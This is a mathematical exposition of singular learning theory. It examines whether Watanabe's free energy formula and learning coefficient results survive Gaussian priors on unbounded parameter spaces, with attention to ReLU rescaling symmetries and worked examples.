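# Unbounded parameter spaces, rescaling symmetries and Gaussian priors in singular learning theory

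## The free energy formula and the assumption of bounded parameters

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that describes how models behave on large samples when many parameter values produce the same probability distribution, where classical large-sample theory fails. Sumio Watanabe developed it from the late 1990s onwards, using algebraic geometry. It covers models such as neural networks, mixture models, hidden Markov models and matrix factorizations. Its best-known result is a formula for the marginal likelihood in which the learning coefficient λ replaces half the number of parameters.

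The standard proofs of the free energy formula assume that the parameters lie in a bounded region. People who work with Bayesian neural networks usually put a Gaussian prior on all of R^d instead, and in networks with ReLU units the set of parameters that fit perfectly extends to infinity. Whether the formula still holds in this setting depends on the model.

### Definitions

A statistical model is a family of probability densities p(x|w), one for each parameter w in a set W inside R^d. For a neural network, x stands for an input together with its output, and w lists all the weights and biases. A true density q(x), unknown to the statistician, generates independent observations X_1, …, X_n. Before seeing them the statistician chooses a prior φ(w), a probability density on W. After seeing them, Bayes' rule gives the posterior density

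φ(w) p(X_1|w) ··· p(X_n|w) / Z_n, where Z_n = ∫ φ(w) p(X_1|w) ··· p(X_n|w) dw.

The normalizing constant Z_n is the marginal likelihood, the density that the model and prior together assign to the sample. The free energy is F_n = −log Z_n, so a low free energy means the model predicted the data well. Statisticians often choose between models by comparing their free energies.

How far a parameter is from the truth depends on the Kullback-Leibler loss, the average log-likelihood gap

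K(w) = ∫ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x|w) ) dx.

This is never negative, and it is zero exactly where p(x|w) is the same density as q(x). The parameters with K(w) = 0 form the minimum set W_0. Assume from here on that W_0 is not empty, which means that the model can represent the truth exactly. Write S_n for the average log loss of the truth on the sample, −(1/n) Σ log q(X_i), and K_n(w) for the sample version of K(w), the average of log( q(X_i) / p(X_i|w) ). Then

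F_n = nS_n − log ∫ exp(−nK_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

No choice of model or prior affects the first term. Everything of interest sits in the integral, and for large n the integrand is tiny except where K is small. So what matters is how much prior probability lies close to W_0. The sublevel volume measures this:

V(t) = the prior probability that K(w) < t.

### The formula

In the standard theory V(t) behaves, for small t, like a constant times t^λ (−log t)^(m−1). The exponent λ is a positive rational number, the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number between 1 and d, its multiplicity. The free energy formula is

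F_n = nS_n + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1),

where O_p(1) stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. Watanabe, in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, proved a version for the average over samples. The statement for F_n as a random quantity appears as a theorem in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012).

The passage from V to F_n is short if one first pretends that K_n equals K. Since exp(−nK) is the integral of n exp(−nt) over all t above K, exchanging the order of integration gives

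∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw = ∫_0^∞ n exp(−nt) V(t) dt = ∫_0^∞ exp(−s) V(s/n) ds.

Substituting V(s/n) ≈ C s^λ n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) turns the right-hand side into C Γ(λ+1) n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), and minus its logarithm is λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant. This calculation holds whether or not W is bounded, as long as the prior has total mass one and V has this form near zero. The harder part of the proof shows that the random difference between K_n and K adds only a bounded amount.

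The same λ governs prediction. Averaging p(x|w) over the posterior gives a predictive density for the next observation, and the generalization error G_n is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to it. The predictive density of the next point is the ratio Z_{n+1}/Z_n, so

E[G_n] = E[F_{n+1}] − E[F_n] − S,

with S the entropy of q. The increment of λ log n from n to n+1 is about λ/n, which suggests

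E[G_n] = λ/n + o(1/n).

The free energy formula only suggests the λ/n law, because a bounded remainder in F_n could have increments larger than 1/n. In the original paper, Watanabe drew the conclusion only on the condition that G_n has an asymptotic expansion. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, instead derives λ/n from the limiting shape of the posterior. The free energy formula and the λ/n law are therefore separate results, and one could hold without the other if the assumptions changed.

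### The zeta function

To find λ and m, Watanabe's theory uses the zeta function of the model,

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

a function of a complex number z. (If K is unbounded one can integrate only over the region where K is below some small ε, as the original paper does; the part that matters for λ is the same.) Group the parameters by their value of K, and the integral becomes ∫ t^z V′(t) dt. Suppose V′(t) were exactly t^(λ−1) between 0 and 1. Then

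∫_0^1 t^(z+λ−1) dt = 1/(z+λ).

The integral converges only when the real part of z exceeds −λ, but the expression on the right is defined everywhere except at z = −λ, where it has a pole. An extra factor (−log t)^(m−1) in the integrand changes the result to (m−1)!/(z+λ)^m, which has a pole of order m. So the exponent of the volume determines the position of the pole, and the power of the logarithm determines its order. In the standard theory, ζ extends to the whole complex plane with poles only at negative rational numbers. The largest pole is −λ, and its order is m. Poles further to the left correspond to higher powers of t, which vanish faster as t → 0.

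Everything becomes explicit when K is a product of powers. Take W to be the unit cube, with every coordinate between 0 and 1, and let

K(w) = w_1^(2k_1) ··· w_d^(2k_d), φ(w) proportional to w_1^(h_1) ··· w_d^(h_d),

where the k_j and h_j are non-negative whole numbers and at least one k_j is positive. The integral splits into one factor per coordinate:

∫_0^1 w_j^(2k_j z + h_j) dw_j = 1/(2k_j z + h_j + 1).

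Each factor with k_j > 0 has a pole at z = −(h_j+1)/(2k_j), and a coordinate with k_j = 0 contributes only a constant. Hence λ is the smallest of the numbers (h_j+1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of coordinates that attain this minimum. A large k_j lowers λ because it makes K very flat near w_j = 0, so more parameters are nearly perfect, while a large h_j raises λ by reducing the prior density there.

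Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, compares two small cases that show the effect of a tie. For K = w² on the interval from −1 to 1 with a uniform prior, V(t) is √t, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. For K = a²b² on the corresponding square, K < t means |ab| < √t, and a direct integration gives

V(t) = √t (1 + ½ log(1/t)).

Here λ is still 1/2, although there are now two parameters, and m = 2. These values agree with the zeta function, 1/(2z+1)², which has a double pole at −1/2.

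### Resolution of singularities and the regular case

Few models come with K in this form. The set W_0 can have crossings, cusps and worse, and near such points no quadratic approximation of K is any use. A theorem that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964 gets round this. For any real analytic K (one that a convergent power series represents near each point) there is a change of variables w = g(u), spread over several coordinate patches, after which in each patch

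K(g(u)) = u_1^(2k_1) ··· u_d^(2k_d),

φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u_1^(h_1) ··· u_d^(h_d)|,

with b positive. Here |g′(u)| is the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which g stretches volume. It is usually the source of the h_j, since the prior itself is normally positive on W_0. The substitution breaks the zeta function into a sum of integrals of the kind just computed. The learning coefficient is the smallest (h_j+1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates in all patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in a single patch that attain it. Different resolutions of the same K have different exponents, but λ and m always come out the same. In plain words, the change of variables pulls a tangled zero set apart until it looks, locally, like a few coordinate planes meeting at right angles.

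The simplest use of the method recovers classical statistics. In the regular case W_0 is a single interior point, the matrix of second derivatives of K there is positive definite and the prior is positive at the point. After a suitable change of coordinates K is w_1² + … + w_d² near it. In the region where w_1 is the largest coordinate in absolute value, set w_1 = u_1 and w_j = u_1 u_j for the others. Then

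K = u_1² (1 + u_2² + … + u_d²), |g′(u)| = |u_1|^(d−1).

The bracket stays between 1 and d, so it cannot change the exponent. The coordinate u_1 has k_1 = 1 and h_1 = d−1, which gives (h_1 + 1)/(2k_1) = d/2. No other coordinate has a positive k_j, so m = 1. The free energy is then nS_n + (d/2) log n + O_p(1). The second term, half of log n for each parameter, is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), Gideon Schwarz's 1978 rule for comparing models.

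Singular models pay less. Watanabe works through K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, the loss of a small neural network with three parameters. One of its four patches is a = a′, b = b′, c = a′b′(b′c′ − 1), and substituting gives

K = a′² b′⁴ (c′² + 1), |g′| = |a′ b′²|.

The coordinate a′ gives (1+1)/2 = 1 and b′ gives (2+1)/4 = 3/4. The other patches give nothing smaller, so λ = 3/4, half the regular value of 3/2. The network a tanh(bx) + c tanh(dx) fitted to the zero function, an example from around 1999, has four parameters and λ = 2/3, whereas a regular model with four parameters would have λ = 2.

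In the three-parameter example, K vanishes exactly when c = 0 and either a or b is zero, so the minimum set in R³ consists of two lines that cross at the origin and run to infinity. Watanabe deals with this in half a sentence, by taking a prior on a sufficiently large compact set.

### Compact sets in the theorems, Gaussian priors in practice

That choice is a standing assumption of the theory. A subset of R^d is compact if it is closed and bounded, and the first of the "Fundamental Conditions" behind the free energy formula in Watanabe's 2012 paper requires W to be compact. The original theorem instead assumes a smooth prior that vanishes outside a compact set, which is nearly equivalent. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, again uses such a prior, and the 2022 review assumes a compact parameter set "for simplicity".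 Recent papers by others, *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) and *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), also state the formula for a compact set of parameters. The theory's other conditions include analyticity and bounded variance.

Drton and Plummer (2013) remark in passing, in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, that compactness of the whole parameter space matters only when W_0 is not already compact. They do not prove this, and it seems too permissive as stated, because even when W_0 is compact, K can approach zero far from the origin without ever reaching it. Still, the remark is partly right, since problems start when there are parameters with K close to zero arbitrarily far from the origin.

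Practice looks different. The usual prior for a Bayesian neural network is the isotropic Gaussian, with independent components of mean zero and common variance σ²:

φ(w) = (2πσ²)^(−d/2) exp( −‖w‖² / (2σ²) ).

It is positive on all of R^d. Its popularity owes something to convenience, since

−log φ(w) = ‖w‖² / (2σ²) + constant,

so maximizing the posterior density amounts to minimizing the ordinary training loss plus an L2 penalty, the sum of squared weights times 1/(2σ²). Machine learning practitioners know a closely related device as weight decay. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) describes this prior as a standard choice and recommends it. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies ensembles of networks to forecasts of the El Niño climate cycle, treats it as the default in Bayesian deep learning too, and cites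 earlier experiments in which a logistic prior and a mixture of two Gaussians performed about as well.

Some papers use both conventions. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) take W to be a compact neighbourhood of the origin when they set up a small ReLU network, but then estimate its learning coefficient with a normal prior of standard deviation 50, which has unbounded support.

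Drton and Plummer do something similar with a mixture of two normal distributions of variance one. The model has three parameters: a mixing weight α, with a uniform prior, and two means, each with a normal prior of variance 16. For sample sizes from 50 to 100, they simulated the marginal likelihood 200 times each, divided it by the likelihood under the true distribution, and plotted twice the average logarithm of this ratio against log n. The formula predicts a line of slope −2λ. When the data came from a two-component mixture, the fitted slope was −2.98, against −3 for a regular model with three parameters. When the data came from a single standard normal, the slope was −1.62, against a prediction of −1.5 from λ = 3/4. This second case lies outside the compact setting, because a component with weight zero can have any mean and W_0 is therefore unbounded. The fitted slope is still reasonably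 close to the prediction, but samples of at most 100 observations are weak evidence about limits.

### The rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks

In the mixture the unbounded direction appears only for special data. ReLU networks have one always. A ReLU unit computes max(0, z), and max(0, cz) = c max(0, z) for every c > 0. Consider a hidden neuron with incoming weights u, bias b and outgoing weights v. Its contribution to the next layer satisfies

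(v/c) · max(0, ⟨cu, x⟩ + cb) = v · max(0, ⟨u, x⟩ + b) for every c > 0.

Replacing (u, b, v) by (cu, cb, v/c) leaves the network's function unchanged. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) gives this rescaling symmetry for a single neuron without bias, and *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) writes it out for networks of any depth, with one free positive scalar for each hidden neuron. The orbit of a parameter w is the set of parameters reachable from w by such rescalings. They all compute the same function, so K is constant along an orbit.

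If W is all of R^d and W_0 is not empty, then W_0 is unbounded for every ReLU network with at least one hidden neuron.

- If u or b is non-zero, let c grow. The rescaled parameter stays in W_0, and its norm is at least c times the norm of (u, b).
- If u and b are both zero but v is not, let c shrink to zero, and v/c grows without limit.
- If all three are zero, the neuron outputs nothing, so v can take any value without effect.

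The smallest example has one input and two parameters, f(x) = v max(0, ux), with unit Gaussian noise on the output and inputs of both signs. Let the true function be max(0, x). For u > 0 the loss is a constant times (uv − 1)², and no parameters with u ≤ 0 give the true function. So W_0 is the branch of the hyperbola uv = 1 with u > 0, which extends to infinity along both axes. Restricting the parameters to a bounded box keeps only a finite arc of this branch, and where the box cuts it off has nothing to do with the model or the data.

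The symmetry also rules out the regular case. Differentiating the rescaled network with respect to c at c = 1 gives zero, so the function does not change, to first order, in the direction (u, b, −v). Murfet and colleagues use this to show that the second-derivative matrix of K is degenerate at every true parameter in which some hidden neuron has a non-zero incoming weight or bias. They also point out that K for a ReLU network need not be analytic, so the standard theorem does not strictly apply even on a compact set. Analytic activation functions avoid this problem. Polynomial models such as matrix factorizations also have an analytic K, but they have rescaling symmetries of their own.

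### What a cut-off can and cannot repair

One might hope to restore compactness cheaply, by cutting the Gaussian off at some enormous radius R where it has almost no mass left. For an analytic K that meets the theory's other conditions this repairs half of the formula. The marginal likelihood over all of R^d is at least the part that comes from the ball of radius R, and on the ball the standard theorem applies, with some coefficient λ_R and multiplicity m_R. So for every R large enough that the open ball meets W_0,

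F_n ≤ nS_n + λ_R log n − (m_R − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

Watanabe remarked in the original paper that the upper bound does not need the compact support.

The lower bound also requires control of the parameters outside the ball. Up to factors that are powers of R, the prior mass there is exp(−R²/(2σ²)). This mass is tiny but fixed, while the marginal likelihood from inside the ball, relative to the likelihood of the truth, shrinks like n^(−λ). The two become comparable at a radius of about σ√(2λ log n), which is roughly 17 for σ = 1, λ = 10 and a million observations, and grows without limit as n does. The Gaussian tail alone therefore doesn't make any single ball large enough for all sample sizes, and some property of K must keep the distant parameters from mattering. If they do matter, F_n could fall below all these upper bounds, by a growing power of log log n or by a smaller multiple of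 log n. The λ/n law for the generalization error would then be in doubt, as would the claim that the posterior settles near the most singular points of W_0. Which of these conclusions still hold for a Gaussian prior on R^d, and for which models?

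## Where the proofs use compactness

The answer depends on how the proof uses the boundedness of the parameter set, so we need to state the conditions in full. Let f(x, w) = log( q(x) / p(x|w) ) be the log-likelihood ratio. Its average is K(w) under q and K_n(w) over the sample.

### The conditions

Watanabe's 2012 paper assumes that K attains its minimum at an interior point of W, and adds four Fundamental Conditions.

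1. W is compact and has interior points, and finitely many analytic inequalities describe it.
2. The prior is a product φ = φ_1 φ_2, with φ_1 ≥ 0 analytic and φ_2 > 0 infinitely differentiable.
3. For some s ≥ 6, the map from w to the function f(·, w) is analytic on an open set containing W, with values in L^s(q), the space of functions whose s-th power has a finite average under q.
4. There are positive constants ε and C with E[f²] ≤ C·E[f] wherever K(w) ≤ ε. Watanabe calls this relatively finite variance.

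Other versions differ in ways that matter on R^d. Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, also requires M^s to have a finite average, where M(x) is the supremum of |f(x, w)| over a neighbourhood of W. Lin (2012), in *Useful Facts about RLCT*, lists six conditions from Watanabe's 2009 book, including a supremum condition. (RLCT stands for real log canonical threshold, the algebraic geometers' name for λ.) For regression, *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (2009) puts the analyticity condition on the difference between the model's regression function and the true one. Watanabe's 2022 review requires the variance bound at every parameter, and notes that the bound follows from compactness wherever K > 0.

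Watanabe (2007) requires W to be compact because infinity is in general a singularity, even if f is analytic at every finite w. He says that when infinity is not a singularity, one can make R^d compact by adding a single point at infinity, and the theorems carry over. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) repeats the suggestion, on the condition that f extends analytically to a neighbourhood of infinity.

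Rescaling symmetries rule out extending K continuously to a single point added at infinity. For example, K = (uv − 1)² is zero along the curve uv = 1, which runs to infinity, so a continuous extension would have to be zero at the added point. But K grows without limit along the line u = v.

The Gaussian prior causes a second problem. In the coordinates y = w/‖w‖², which move infinity to the origin, its density is proportional to ‖y‖^(−2d) exp( −1/(2σ²‖y‖²) ). The density and all its derivatives vanish at y = 0, which violates the second condition. Watanabe's example of a bad prior is almost the same function, exp(−1/‖w‖²). He warns that the errors may not shrink like 1/n if the only true parameter is where this prior is zero.

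### Splitting the problem in two

The integral to estimate is I_n = ∫ exp(−nK_n(w)) φ(w) dw. Wherever K > 0, define the normalized fluctuation

ξ_n(w) = (1/√n) Σ ( K(w) − f(X_i, w) ) / √K(w).

It has mean zero, and nK_n = nK − √(nK) ξ_n. Since √(nK) |ξ_n| is at most nK/2 + ξ_n²/2,

nK/2 − ξ_n²/2 ≤ nK_n ≤ 3nK/2 + ξ_n²/2.

Watanabe's 2007 proof uses the same inequality. If the supremum of ξ_n² over all parameters is bounded in probability, then, up to a bounded random factor, I_n lies between the integrals of exp(−3nK/2) and exp(−nK/2) against the prior. The sublevel volume V(t) determines the size of both integrals. The free energy formula therefore follows from this bound on ξ_n and the fact that V(t) behaves like t^λ (−log t)^(m−1). The standard proofs of both use compactness.

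Bounding the contribution from parameters with K ≥ ε does not require compactness. The prior has total mass one, so these parameters add at most exp(−nε/2) to the integral of exp(−nK/2). This leaves the region where K < ε.

### The minimum of K

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* obtains an optimal parameter from the fact that a continuous function on a compact set attains its minimum. For any δ > 0, the points of W at distance δ or more from W_0 also form a compact set. K is positive on this set, so by the same fact it exceeds some ε > 0 there. Every parameter with K < ε is then within δ of W_0, where a resolution describes K.

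Both conclusions can fail on R^d. The function (uv − 1)² + u² gets arbitrarily close to zero along v = 1/u as u → 0, but it is never zero, so W_0 is empty.

Even a compact W_0 is no protection. Let each observation have mean w/(1 + w²) and Gaussian noise of variance one, and let the true mean be 0. Then

K(w) = w² / ( 2(1 + w²)² ),

which is zero only at w = 0 but tends to zero again as w grows. At w = √n the product nK is about 1/2, so the likelihood hardly penalizes that parameter at all. This contradicts a claim in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, that compactness is unnecessary when W_0 stays in a bounded region because distant contributions fall off exponentially. The same example bears out the doubt about Drton and Plummer's similar remark.

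In this example, λ depends on the tail of the prior. K < t holds near zero and also where |w| is above roughly 1/√(2t). A Gaussian prior gives the region far from zero a probability of about exp(−1/(4σ²t)), which is negligible, so λ = 1/2. A prior whose density falls like |w|^(−3/2) gives that region a probability of order t^(1/4), so λ drops to 1/4.

### Finitely many charts

A resolution map g is proper, meaning that the preimage of every compact set is compact. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) shows in detail how this leads to a finite calculation. For any point x of W_0, the set of u with g(u) = x is compact, so finitely many coordinate charts cover it. Together, the images of these charts cover a neighbourhood of x. If they did not, some sequence x_i converging to x would avoid them all. By properness, preimages of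 the x_i would lie in a compact set, so a subsequence of them would converge to some u with g(u) = x. This u lies in one of the charts, and since that chart is open, it would also contain preimages of some of the x_i, which is a contradiction.

Because W is compact, finitely many such neighbourhoods cover W_0. The exponent λ is therefore a minimum over finitely many charts, and some point of W_0 attains it. The constant in front of t^λ (−log t)^(m−1) is also a finite sum.

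On R^d there may be infinitely many charts, and the local learning coefficients need not have a minimum. Lin defines the threshold on a non-compact set as the minimum of the local ones, "if this minimum exists". For an example with no minimum, let each observation have mean μ(w) and Gaussian noise of variance one, with true mean 0. Weierstrass's theorem on entire functions provides an analytic μ with a zero of order k at w = k for every positive integer k. Near w = k the loss behaves like (w − k)^(2k), so the local coefficient is 1/(2k). These coefficients approach zero, but none equals zero. The upper bounds from fixed balls then imply that F_n − nS_n grows more slowly than any positive multiple of log n.

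Even if all the local coefficients are equal, the constants can add up to infinity. For K = (uv − 1)², the part of the square 0 < u, v < R where K < t has area about 4√t log R. The exponent is 1/2 for every R, but the constant 4 log R grows without bound as R increases. A prior that falls off fast enough makes the corresponding weighted sum finite.

Restricting the parameters to a compact set introduces a boundary that can affect λ. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* points out that unbounded rescaling orbits always meet this boundary. If the most singular parameters lie only there, λ depends on the boundary's shape. For example, λ is 1/2 for K = (x + y)² on the plane. On the quadrant where x and y are both non-negative, the region K < t is a triangle of area t/2, so λ is 1.

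### Bounded fluctuations

On W_0 the definition of ξ_n gives 0/0. The resolution fixes this because in each chart f(x, g(u)) equals u_1^(k_1) ··· u_d^(k_d) times an analytic function a(x, u), and the product of powers cancels. Watanabe then shows that ξ_n, as a function of u, converges to a Gaussian process uniformly over the compact preimage of the region K ≤ ε. He also bounds the average of sup |ξ_n|⁶ by a constant that does not depend on n. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) also uses the fact that a Gaussian process with continuous paths on a compact set has a finite maximum to bound the error of the maximum likelihood estimate.

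How badly this fails on R^d depends on how many different functions the model can produce. Suppose first that each observation is a vector of M numbers, Y = μ(w) + noise, where the noise ε is standard Gaussian. Write δ(w) for the difference between μ(w) and the true mean. Then

f = ‖δ‖²/2 − ⟨ε, δ⟩, K = ‖δ‖²/2, ξ_n(w) = √2 ⟨G, δ/‖δ‖⟩,

where G is 1/√n times the sum of the n noise vectors, again a standard Gaussian vector. So |ξ_n(w)| ≤ √2 ‖G‖ for every w in R^d at once. Compactness plays no part in this, and only V(t) can spoil the free energy formula.

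Regression with random inputs can behave very differently. Watanabe's example of trouble at infinity is the model y = a sin(bx) + noise with true function zero, for which he notes that no maximum likelihood estimate exists. The fluctuations are unbounded for the same reason. Take the inputs X_i from a continuous distribution on an interval and let the noise terms ε_i have variance one. For small a and large b,

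ξ_n ≈ (2/√n) Σ ε_i sin(bX_i).

Kronecker's theorem on simultaneous approximation implies that, for almost every sample, some b brings every sin(bX_i) arbitrarily close to the sign of ε_i. The sum is then nearly Σ|ε_i|, so the supremum of ξ_n is at least about 1.6√n. But frequencies that fit the noise this well are typically exponentially large in n, so a Gaussian prior gives them almost no weight. Uniform convergence therefore fails, but in a region that may not affect the integral.

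### Integrable suprema and finite variance

The supremum condition on f fails on R^d even for the simplest regular model. If Y has mean w and variance one, and the true mean is 0, then f = w²/2 − wY, which is unbounded in w for every value of Y. Yet with a Gaussian prior of variance σ² one can do the integral exactly. With Ȳ the sample mean,

F_n = nS_n + ½ log(1 + nσ²) − n²σ²Ȳ² / ( 2(1 + nσ²) ).

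The last term stays bounded in probability, so the free energy formula holds with λ = 1/2 and m = 1. The conditions are sufficient but far from necessary.

For the variance condition, return to vector observations with Gaussian noise. The cross term in f² averages to zero, since the noise has mean zero, and

E[f²] = ‖δ‖² + ‖δ‖⁴/4 = 2K + K² = K(2 + K).

*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* gives this calculation for polynomial networks, with C equal to 2 plus the maximum of K over the compact parameter set. On R^d, K usually has no maximum, and then the 2022 version of the condition fails because it requires a single C that works for all parameters. But wherever K ≤ ε, the ratio E[f²]/E[f] is at most 2 + ε, even if this region is unbounded. The condition of the 2012 paper therefore holds on all of R^d. The supremum condition restricted to the region K ≤ ε also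 holds, because |f| ≤ ε + √(2ε)‖noise‖ there.

The failure at large K is also less serious than it looks. The proof requires a bound on the variance of ξ_n, and here that variance, (E[f²] − K²)/K, equals 2 wherever K > 0.

Random inputs change the result. Let Δ(x) be the difference between the model's regression function and the true one, with noise of variance one. Then K = E[Δ²]/2 and

E[f²] = 2K + E[Δ⁴]/4,

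which is K(2 + K) only if Δ² is the same at almost every input. If the possible Δ all lie in a fixed finite-dimensional space of functions with finite fourth moments, as for networks with polynomial activations and suitable inputs, then E[Δ⁴] is at most a constant κ times (E[Δ²])². In that case E[f²] ≤ 2K + κK², and the ratio again stays bounded where K is small.

A single ReLU neuron with a bias shows what can go wrong otherwise. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, let the true function be zero, and choose the weights so that the network computes s·max(0, x − 1 + η), a ramp of slope s on the last stretch of length η. Direct integration gives

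K = s²η³/6, E[f²]/K = 2 + (3/10) s²η².

If s = η^(−5/4) and η goes to zero, then K goes to zero like √η, while the ratio grows like 1/√η. Tall, narrow errors are small on average but have large fourth moments. So even the weaker condition fails, at parameters that are close to the truth as measured by K but far from the origin in R^d.

Simulations outside the theorem's conditions have still agreed well with the theory. Watanabe (2007) tests his results on reduced rank regression, which predicts an output through a product of two matrices, with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation about 158 on every matrix entry. For a true matrix of rank 3 and 500 observations, the generalization error averaged 0.0284 over 25 samples when the model had rank 3, compared with a theoretical λ/n of 0.027. For models of rank 4 to 6, the averages were about 3% above theory. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log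 Canonical Thresholds*, also assumes compactness but puts normal priors on the means of a two-component normal mixture. His estimates of λ, averaged over 1,000 simulations, fell from 0.835 at 50 observations to 0.764 at 1,000, close to the exact value of 0.75. Small deviations, such as one of order log log n in F_n, would be hard to detect in experiments of this size.

### Cutting the Gaussian off at a growing radius

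A short calculation that requires no condition on K sharpens the earlier estimate that a cut-off for the Gaussian must lie at a radius of about σ√(2λ log n). For any fixed w, exp(−nK_n(w)) is the product of the ratios p(X_i|w)/q(X_i), and its average over samples is at most 1. Exchanging the order of integration then shows that the part of I_n from ‖w‖ > R is, on average, at most the prior probability of ‖w‖ > R. By Markov's inequality, this part exceeds a hundred times that probability in at most 1% of samples.

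The tail probability must therefore not exceed the main term, the n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) that comes from a fixed ball meeting W_0. For large R the Gaussian tail is of order R^(d−2) exp(−R²/(2σ²)). Setting

R_n² = 2σ²( λ log n + a log log n )

makes it of order n^(−λ) (log n)^(d/2−1−a), which is no larger than the main term once a ≥ d/2 − m.

For large networks that radius is misleadingly small, because a Gaussian in d dimensions has most of its mass near radius σ√d. For every d and n, the prior probability that ‖w‖ > σ√d + σ√(2λ log n) is at most n^(−λ). The smallest language model that Urdshals and colleagues study has 14 million parameters, so √d is about 3,700. Their estimates of the local coefficient are in the hundreds, though they call such values unrealistic. With λ = 300 and a billion observations, √(2λ log n) is only about 110. Even the least demanding cut-off must contain most of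 the prior mass.

There is also a difficulty inside the ball. Watanabe's theorem bounds the remainder as n grows for each fixed R, but it does not cover a radius that grows with n. The number of charts, the constant in V(t), the supremum of ξ_n and the sample size at which the formula becomes accurate can all depend on R. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the theory as "inherently asymptotic" for this kind of reason and develops finite-sample bounds instead.

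Suppose that, at every sample size, the integral over the ball of radius R is at most A(R) n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). If A(R) grows like R^p, then at R = R_n the lower bound on F_n drops by (p/2) log log n. The coefficient of log n is unchanged, but the multiplicity is no longer certain. If A(R) grows like exp(κR²), the bound drops by 2κσ²λ log n, so λ is no longer certain either. In the sine model, the supremum of ξ_n over |b| ≤ R grows roughly like 2√(log R), so the factor exp(½ sup ξ_n²) is about R². This lowers the bound by about log log n.

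Part of this loss comes from treating the prior as equally dense throughout the ball. One can instead divide R^d into shells r ≤ ‖w‖ < r + 1 and multiply the constant for each shell by the prior density there, which is at most a multiple of exp(−r²/(2σ²)). If the shell constants grow no faster than a power of r, the sum converges and the loss disappears. Polynomial models satisfy such a bound on the volume. For a general analytic K, the constants can grow faster than the Gaussian shrinks, or the exponent can keep falling from shell to shell, as it does for the function μ with zeros of increasing order.

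## Three ways a minimum set becomes unbounded

How fast the shell constants grow depends on how K behaves far from the origin. The set of parameters where K is close to zero can be unbounded for three reasons. The network may have a continuous symmetry. It may have more neurons than are needed to represent the true function, so that some can contribute nothing or cancel each other. Or the true function may be one that the network approaches only as its weights grow. All three can occur at once in a ReLU network, which makes them easy to confuse.

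The minimum set depends strongly on the true distribution even in the two-parameter model f(x) = a tanh(bx), with inputs uniform between −1 and 1 and Gaussian noise of variance one.

- If the truth is tanh(x), W_0 consists of the two points (1, 1) and (−1, −1).
- If the truth is the zero function, W_0 consists of both coordinate axes.
- If the truth is f(x) = x, W_0 is empty. But with a = 1/b and b tending to zero, a tanh(bx) tends to x, so K tends to zero while a grows without limit.

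This model has no rescaling symmetry, so neither of its troublesome cases has anything to do with orbits.

### Symmetry orbits

A symmetry of a network is an invertible map on its parameters that leaves the function unchanged, and these symmetries form a group. For a ReLU network with H hidden neurons, the rescaling group consists of all lists (c_1, …, c_H) of positive numbers. Each list multiplies the weight from neuron k to neuron j by c_j/c_k and the bias of neuron j by c_j, where c is 1 for inputs and outputs. If no weight is zero, different lists send the parameter to different points, so its orbit has H dimensions.

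Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, work through the three-parameter network u max(0, vx + w). Rescaling preserves the products uv and uw and the sign of u, and these determine the orbit when u is not zero. When u = 0, both products are zero for every v and w, so these quantities don't distinguish the infinitely many orbits in that plane, all of which compute the zero function. In larger networks, the corresponding coordinates are products of weights along paths through the network. ResNet18, a standard image classifier, has about 10^53 such products, too many to list.

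An orbit on its own is a mild degeneracy. Suppose that W_0 coincides with a parameter's orbit near that parameter, and that K grows quadratically in the other d − H directions. Murfet and colleagues call this situation minimally singular, and the local learning coefficient is then (d − H)/2. W_0 has no crossings or cusps there, and the only difficulty is that the orbit is unbounded.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the symmetries of other neural network components. The table pairs several of these with a two-parameter example. Its last column gives the area of the region where K < t within distance R of the origin, up to constant factors, for small t and large R. These areas follow from direct calculation.

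| Component | Change that preserves the function | Example | Area where K < t |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU neuron | incoming weights times c, outgoing divided by c, c > 0 | v max(0, ux), truth max(0, x) | √t log R |
| Activation x^r | incoming times c, outgoing divided by c^r, c ≠ 0 | v(ux)², truth x² | √t √R |
| Query and key matrices | W_Q becomes W_Q g⁻¹ and W_K becomes W_K gᵀ, g invertible | score ab, truth ab = 1 | √t log R |
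| Weights before normalization | all weights times c, c > 0 | direction of (w_1, w_2) | √t R² |
| Weights before a softmax | add the same vector to every row | difference w_1 − w_2 | √t R |
| tanh neuron | flip the signs of incoming and outgoing weights | a tanh(bx), truth tanh(x) | t |

The areas differ because the region around an orbit can narrow or widen farther from the origin. Around the hyperbola uv = 1, the region's width falls like 1/R, so its total area grows like log R. With the activation x², the orbit is the curve vu² = 1. The width there falls only like 1/√v where v is large, so the total area grows like √R.

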